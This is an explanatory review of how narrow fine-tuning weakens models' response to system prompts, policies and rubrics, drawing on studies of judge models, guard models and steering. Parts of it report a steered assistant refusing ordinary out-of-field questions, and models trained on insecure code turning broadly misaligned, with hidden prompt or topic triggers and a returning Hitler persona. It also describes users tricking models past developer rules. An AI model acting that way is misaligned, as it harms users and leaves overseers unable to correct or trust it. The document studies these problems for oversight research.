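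### Model size

Using a larger model does not by itself prevent forgetting. Joshi and colleagues repeated their analysis on Qwen2.5-14B and again found severe forgetting with some settings and little or none with others. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning in both their smaller and larger models.

Larger models forgot less in earlier work by Ramasesh and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues point out that this work mostly used sequences of similar tasks, such as one classification task after another. Such tests would miss damage caused by a change of answer format. Among the reasoning models released by Fu and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter model lost about half as much on IFEval as the two 32-billion-parameter models, but differences in training could explain that. A proper test would be to train several sizes of one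 model on the same data and compare them after they had learned the new task equally well.

### Two opposite remedies

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* recommends training only the value matrix, while Goyal and colleagues suggest training only the query and key matrices. These recommendations conflict only if using context is a single ability. The first is meant to preserve a model's ability to learn from solved examples, and the second is meant to preserve its reliance on a supplied text.

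In the first paper's linear network, training only the query and key weights would leave the zero-shot prediction at zero, because the part of the value matrix that turns an input into a prediction without examples is zero after pretraining.

Goyal and colleagues' remedy keeps new facts out of the value matrix, where they would compete with the supplied text, but it changes the weights that the linear network uses to compare a new input with solved examples. Training only the value matrix leaves those weights unchanged but stores the new facts where they compete with the supplied text.

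Each remedy therefore leaves in place the cause of damage that the other removes. Neither paper measured the ability that the other set out to protect, and both found only partial benefits in real language models. Results from larger networks are mixed. Restoring the query and key weights helped HypeNet-5B find information in long texts, which supports leaving those weights unchanged. In the image-and-text models, though, training all the attention weights did little harm as long as the feed-forward layers stayed fixed. Zheng and colleagues had their best results from freezing the bottom layers instead, which raised accuracy on old facts from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried without stored data reached at most 22%.

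A direct test would fine-tune copies of one model in each of these ways, to the same level on the new task, then measure how well each copy learns from new examples in the prompt and uses documents that contradict what it learned in training. Until someone runs that test, developers have to choose what to freeze based on which use of the prompt matters most to them, then check whether the other uses have suffered.

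### The models that are missing

Most of the controlled experiments used open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A rare exception is GPT-4.1 mini, which Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned. Many of the experiments trained on a single dataset for a few hundred or a few thousand steps, whereas leading developers combine many tasks, preference data and reinforcement learning, often over several stages.

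That mixture could reduce the damage, as mixed training data did for mT5 and Vicuna. But the broadly tuned chat models in the hidden-sentence tests still made poorer use of their prompts in most cases.

Comparisons of released models show only the combined effect of all the training stages. Developers could trace a decline to a particular stage by testing how well the versions saved between stages use examples, documents and viewpoints given in context, but few such results have been published.

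## Oversight through system prompts, written policies and rubrics

People who oversee language models do much of their work through the prompt. A company puts its rules for a chatbot in the system prompt. A moderator gives a classifier a written policy and asks whether a post breaks it. An evaluator gives a judge model a rubric, a list of criteria for marking, and asks it to grade another model's answers. If fine-tuning weakens a model's response to its prompt, all of these controls may weaken too. The argument has four steps:

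1. Overseers correct and test models largely by changing the prompt.
2. Some fine-tuning makes models respond less to such changes.
3. Tests on the trained task do not reveal this, because their prompts resemble the training prompts.
4. A fine-tuned model may therefore be harder to correct than its scores suggest.

Developers can also retrain a model, filter its output or withdraw it, but changing the prompt is quicker. Models became less steerable after one-sided training, which supports the claim that narrow fine-tuning erodes their ability to use context. The effect of the chat template on recall is weaker evidence for it. The argument matters most when the fine-tuned model oversees other models, because its mistakes affect how people judge them.

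### Judges trained to grade

A strong general model can grade answers from a rubric, but using such a model for every answer is expensive, so several groups have instead fine-tuned small open models on thousands of graded answers. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) evaluated four of these judges on one another's tests. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus gives a single answer a score, and Auto-J does both.

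| Judge | JudgeLM's test (accuracy) | PandaLM's test (accuracy) | Prometheus's test (correlation with reference scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each answer separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | – |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

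On its own test, Prometheus beat GPT-4, even though GPT-4 had supplied the reference scores. On JudgeLM's test, its accuracy was 24.6% when it had to choose between two answers. Having it score each answer separately and then comparing the scores closed about half the gap to GPT-4, so much of the failure came from the unfamiliar question format.

The judges also responded poorly to new instructions. When the prompt asked for reasoning before the verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual format and gave none. Prompts that named a particular quality to judge, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, left the scores of Auto-J and Prometheus about the same or slightly lower. Huang and colleagues conclude that these judges have lost their general ability to understand instructions. However, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy on a safety test from 71.8% to 86.9%, which doesn't fit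 that conclusion. Their test of worked examples is also weak evidence for it, because the examples lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test by 14 points but also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test by 11.

Another experiment helps explain why a judge's own test can miss such problems. The researchers trained DeBERTa, a classifier about a twentieth the size of a 7B judge, on the same four sets of grading data, and it did about as well as a 7B judge on three of the four tests. A judge can evidently score well in its familiar format without the broad understanding of language that a new rubric requires. When the worse answer in a pair looked more polished, the four fine-tuned judges chose correctly between 17% and 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 did so between 64% and 77% of the time.

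The study compares small fine-tuned judges with GPT-4 but not with the same models before fine-tuning, which is the comparison that matters most for the argument. Some of these models may never have been able to apply a new rubric.

Huang and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to pass the judge's least certain cases to GPT-4. They estimate uncertainty from how widely the judge spreads its probability over possible next tokens, minus the same measure for the model it was trained from. Sending half the cases to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average score from 69.7 to 77.5, close to GPT-4's 78.9.

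Training can also teach a model to use new criteria. *RewardAnything* (2025) reports that existing reward models, which usually learn from a fixed set of preferences, generalize poorly to new principles. The paper's own reward model was trained to follow a principle written in its input, and it adapted to new ones without retraining.

General-purpose judges have trouble with rubrics too, so a judge's failure to follow one doesn't prove that narrow fine-tuning caused it. *RubricEval* (2026) found that even GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 struggled with hard judgements about single criteria, although explicit reasoning helped. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of the marks while keeping their descriptions, then converted the scores back. If a judge relied only on the descriptions, the converted scores would match the originals as closely as a repeat run does, but the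 change affected every judge to some extent.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran a harsher test by reversing the criterion itself for 1,000 medical conversations and leaving the responses unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma responses and 32.2% of pairs with LLaMA responses. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the failures may come from poor reversals, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand.

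### Fixed lists of harms and written policies

Safety classifiers, or guard models, flag harmful requests and responses. Most learn from a fixed list of harms, such as violence and hate speech. These lists don't cover a company's own rules, such as an airline's ban on its chatbot promising refunds. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tested guard models on 543 conversations, each with its own written policy. The policies had a median of ten rules, and none of these rules appeared in the researchers' training data.

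The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations the model catches. A model that flags nothing scores zero.

| Model | Type | Six standard safety tests | Written policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | Fixed list | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| WildGuard | Fixed list | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | General model | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | General model | 76.9 | 70.1 |
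| DynaGuard-8B | Trained on policies and safety data | 81.1 | 73.1 |

WildGuard beats Qwen3-8B by 11 points on the standard tests but trails it by 40 on written policies. A buyer who looked only at the standard tests would choose WildGuard, even though it is much worse at applying new rules. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers train and test the Llama Guard models under a single list of harms, so those tests don't measure how the models perform when the policy changes.

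These guards started from different models, so the table doesn't show that learning a fixed list destroyed anything. Hoover and colleagues also trained copies of one model, Qwen3-4B, on different data.

| Training data | WildGuard's test | Written policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Standard safety data | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Written policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| An equal mixture | 77.2 | 66.7 |
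| An equal mixture, with twice as many supervised examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Standard safety training raised the score on written policies by almost seven points. This counts against the idea that training guards on a fixed list erodes their ability to read a policy, and suggests that they mostly never acquire it. The test isn't decisive, because the untrained model's score was too low to fall much further, and because the researchers had rewritten the safety data as short policies, which gave the model some practice in reading them.

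OpenAI took the policy-reading approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models fine-tuned from its general gpt-oss models. The user supplies a policy, and the model reasons about it before labelling the content. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test with several policies in each prompt, where an answer counts only if the labels for all of them are right. Fine-tuning improved the use of such prompts, with gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scoring 46.3% and the model it came from scoring 32.5%. The much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%.

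The models got worse at other uses of the prompt. In one test, the developer's message tells the model never to write a certain phrase, and the user tries to trick the model into writing it. The larger model's score fell from 0.909 to 0.789 and the smaller one's from 0.661 to 0.439. After fine-tuning, the smaller model did worse on all six tests of this kind. The larger did worse on four but improved on two, including a test of whether it kept its system prompt secret, where its score rose from 0.832 to 0.993. OpenAI doesn't know why the scores fell and advises against using these models as chatbots. The comparison is still the closest real case to the argument's conclusion, because the models improved at their trained task but became less reliable at following a developer's rule.

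Models still struggle to apply a policy when its rules interact. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to name every rule that a conversation violated. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules, and the hardest level restated the policy in an invented framework with its own terms. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model named all the violated rules and no others.

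| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Exact matching is a strict standard, because each conversation violated about six rules on average and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Even so, the safeguard model's fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is large. Its score recovered to 42.3% when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and gave the model the relevant parts of the policy, so it could apply many of the rules but could not combine them. Zhang, He and colleagues didn't test the original gpt-oss model, so we can't tell from these results whether fine-tuning contributed to this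 weakness. Operators can use the same workaround, though it costs more to run.

### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

A guard model can score well on written policies without relying on them much, because a conversation that breaks a rule often looks suspicious anyway. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this by deleting only the violated rule from each policy, which made the correct verdict "safe". Qwen3-4B correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first, but DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on policies had eroded DynaGuard-8B's ability to reason about them.

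That conclusion is premature, because the researchers didn't test Qwen3-8B, the model DynaGuard-8B was fine-tuned from. The test also favours models inclined to answer "safe". Qwen3-4B probably missed most violations, since its F1 score with the full policy was 26.9, against 56.6 for DynaGuard-8B. Shuffling the rules didn't clearly show erosion either. DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points of accuracy and Qwen3-4B lost 2.8, but DynaGuard-8B's individual verdicts were more consistent (87% against 80%).

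The 36% figure matters to operators whatever its cause. If a school decides to allow a banned topic and deletes the rule against it, a guard like this may keep blocking the topic.

One remedy is to train on the same content with policies that require different verdicts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this with 1,908 groups of examples, each pairing an image with one policy that blocks it and another that allows it, so the model can't predict the verdict from the image alone. *SingGuard* (2026) similarly adds altered policies with new labels to its training data. It also has a built-in list of more than 80 types of risk, which operators can narrow, extend or replace in the prompt. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) offers much the same flexibility.

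Li, Zhao and Xiao trained their own guard model on examples that each had a different list of rules. On a test that included shuffled policies and deleted rules, its accuracy was 72.2%, barely above the 71.8% of DynaGuard-8B, which has twice as many weights. Varying the policies is a sensible response, but this result is weak evidence that it solves the problem.

### Instructions that go against training

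The models being overseen present a related problem, because correcting them often means asking for something their training discouraged. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) collects 1,012 such requests in English and Chinese, including writing code without comments, giving deliberately wrong answers and avoiding the usual lists and paragraph breaks. On the English questions, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 75.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 34.4%, with zero on deliberately wrong answers.

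Reasoning usually helped. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2%, against 40.3% for the ordinary version. But it did worse on code without comments (79.7% against 85.4%) and much worse in a category called "question correction" (5.9% against 34.8%).

The paper attributes these failures to habits from supervised fine-tuning, but a comparison of finished models can't establish that. Developers may also have wanted their models to refuse to give false answers. The models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current systems follow such requests.

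*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about what happens inside one model. When told to answer as a student who was weak at mathematics, Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91% of the problems right, compared with 92.5% when told to answer as a strong student.

Their method strengthens a system prompt without changing the weights. At each step, the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the custom system prompt ($z_{\text{sys}}$) and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" ($z_{\text{def}}$). The method then chooses the next token using

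$$z = z_{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{sys}} - z_{\text{def}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much to amplify the difference. Suppose a model has to answer as a six-year-old when asked at what temperature iron melts. With invented scores, the token that begins "1,538" might get 5 under the child's prompt and 6 under the default, while "really", as in "really hot", gets 4 and 1. Normally the exact figure wins by 5 to 4. At $\alpha = 1$ the scores become 4 and 7, and the childlike answer wins.

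The weak student's accuracy fell from 91% to 31.5% at $\alpha = 1$ and to 11% at $\alpha = 2$. The model's ability to act on the instruction was therefore at least partly suppressed rather than lost. But a high $\alpha$ also damages behaviour that should stay the same. At $\alpha = 2$, the strong student's accuracy fell to 75.5%.

A test of restricted assistants shows the drawback more clearly. The system prompt limited Llama-3.1-8B to one field, such as medicine, but the model refused only 18% of ordinary questions outside that field. At $\alpha = 1$ it refused 61%, but the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 99% to 73%. Dong and colleagues describe this acceptance rate as stable, yet it fell in all five of their models at $\alpha = 1$. The method also needs the raw token scores, so they could test it only on open models.

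### Misaligned behaviour that returns

A fine-tuned model may also respond to the prompt in ways its overseers don't expect. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. Developers can reduce this by adding harmless examples to the training data or training on such examples afterwards.

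In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that both remedies can make a model look safer than it is. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. In standard tests, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%, even when up to 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code in training, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

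A topic alone can trigger misaligned answers. Another copy of GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Training on harmless conversations afterwards worked much better than mixing them in. After 10,000 of these conversations, the rate with the Python prompt was 0.41%, which was about ten times the rate without the prompt but still very low.

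A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. However, an overseer who later forbids the behaviour in a system prompt could trigger it. In one experiment, the training data led GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models seldom claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. The results varied widely between training runs, and the questions used the unusual answer format from the training data.

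These models still respond strongly to their prompts, but they respond to how closely a prompt resembles the training data instead of to the request it contains. The experiments therefore support the claim that ordinary tests can miss a problem, but not the claim that fine-tuning makes models less sensitive to context.

### Replies to the argument

A model that ignores some of the text in its prompt can be safer, because a web page may contain a false claim or an injected instruction (text planted to make a model do something its user didn't request). But narrow fine-tuning doesn't reliably teach a model which text to ignore. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tries to make the model say "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The smaller safeguard model's score fell from 0.639 to 0.512 after fine-tuning, so it had become easier for users to manipulate. The instruction-tuned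 models that rejected one-line falsehoods also accepted longer ones.

Many narrowly fine-tuned models are also used only for narrow tasks. A classifier that only sorts product reviews doesn't need to write summaries or adopt viewpoints, and specialization can make it cheaper and more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform its policy-reading gpt-oss-safeguard models. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models for subtle subjects, risks with too few labelled examples, and cases where an explained label matters more than speed.

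This is a good reply if the job stays the same or the developer plans to retrain the model when it changes. It fails when an operator adds a rule to the prompt and assumes the rule works. LlamaGuard3 lets users add their own categories of harm. Hoover and colleagues entered their written policies as categories, and the model scored 13.1.

Mixed training data can also limit the damage. In Hoover and colleagues' experiment, the equal mixture kept nearly all of the gain on standard harms and most of the gain on written policies. Dubiński's results seem to contradict this because the two experiments mixed different kinds of data. Practice on written policies helps a model keep or gain the ability to use them, but adding harmless conversations to insecure code doesn't cancel what the code teaches. Most narrow datasets contain nothing harmful, so Hoover and colleagues' experiment is the better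 guide to ordinary cases. It doesn't show that mixing protects abilities the mixture leaves out.

### A before-and-after test

Developers can check for the problem by giving the original and fine-tuned models the same new rule. The following example and its numbers are invented.

A housing association fine-tunes a model to sort tenants' messages into six departments. The association later adds a line to the system prompt: "If a message mentions a smell of gas, answer EMERGENCY instead of naming a department." The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

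| Test | Correct answer | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ordinary messages, no new rule | Department | 82 | 95 |
| 100 messages about gas, no new rule | Department | 80 | 94 |
| The same 100 messages about gas, with the rule | EMERGENCY | 90 | 35 |
| 100 other messages, with the rule | Department | 81 | 95 |
| The same 100 messages about gas, with the rule repeated after the message | EMERGENCY | 92 | 71 |

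If the association tested only ordinary messages, it would see a 13-point improvement. With the new rule, however, the fine-tuned model would send 65 of 100 reports of gas to an ordinary department or give some other wrong answer, compared with 10 for the original model.

Testing the gas messages without the rule gives the association a baseline for judging whether the rule changes the model's answers. The other messages show whether the model answers "EMERGENCY" too readily. Repeating the rule after the message raises compliance from 35% to 71% with the same weights, so the model could still follow the rule in many of the cases where it had stopped doing so.

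With 100 messages, the margin of error on the 35% figure is about nine points either way, so chance can't explain a fall from 90%. Detecting a fall of five points would take a larger test. The association should also try several unrelated rules, since a model may handle one well by luck. The test should include some prompts that closely resemble the training data and some that don't.

If compliance stays low, the association could add training examples in which the same message needs different answers under different rules, then test the model on rules that weren't in the training data. For something as urgent as a gas leak, it would be safer to have a separate program check each message for the word "gas" before it reaches the model.
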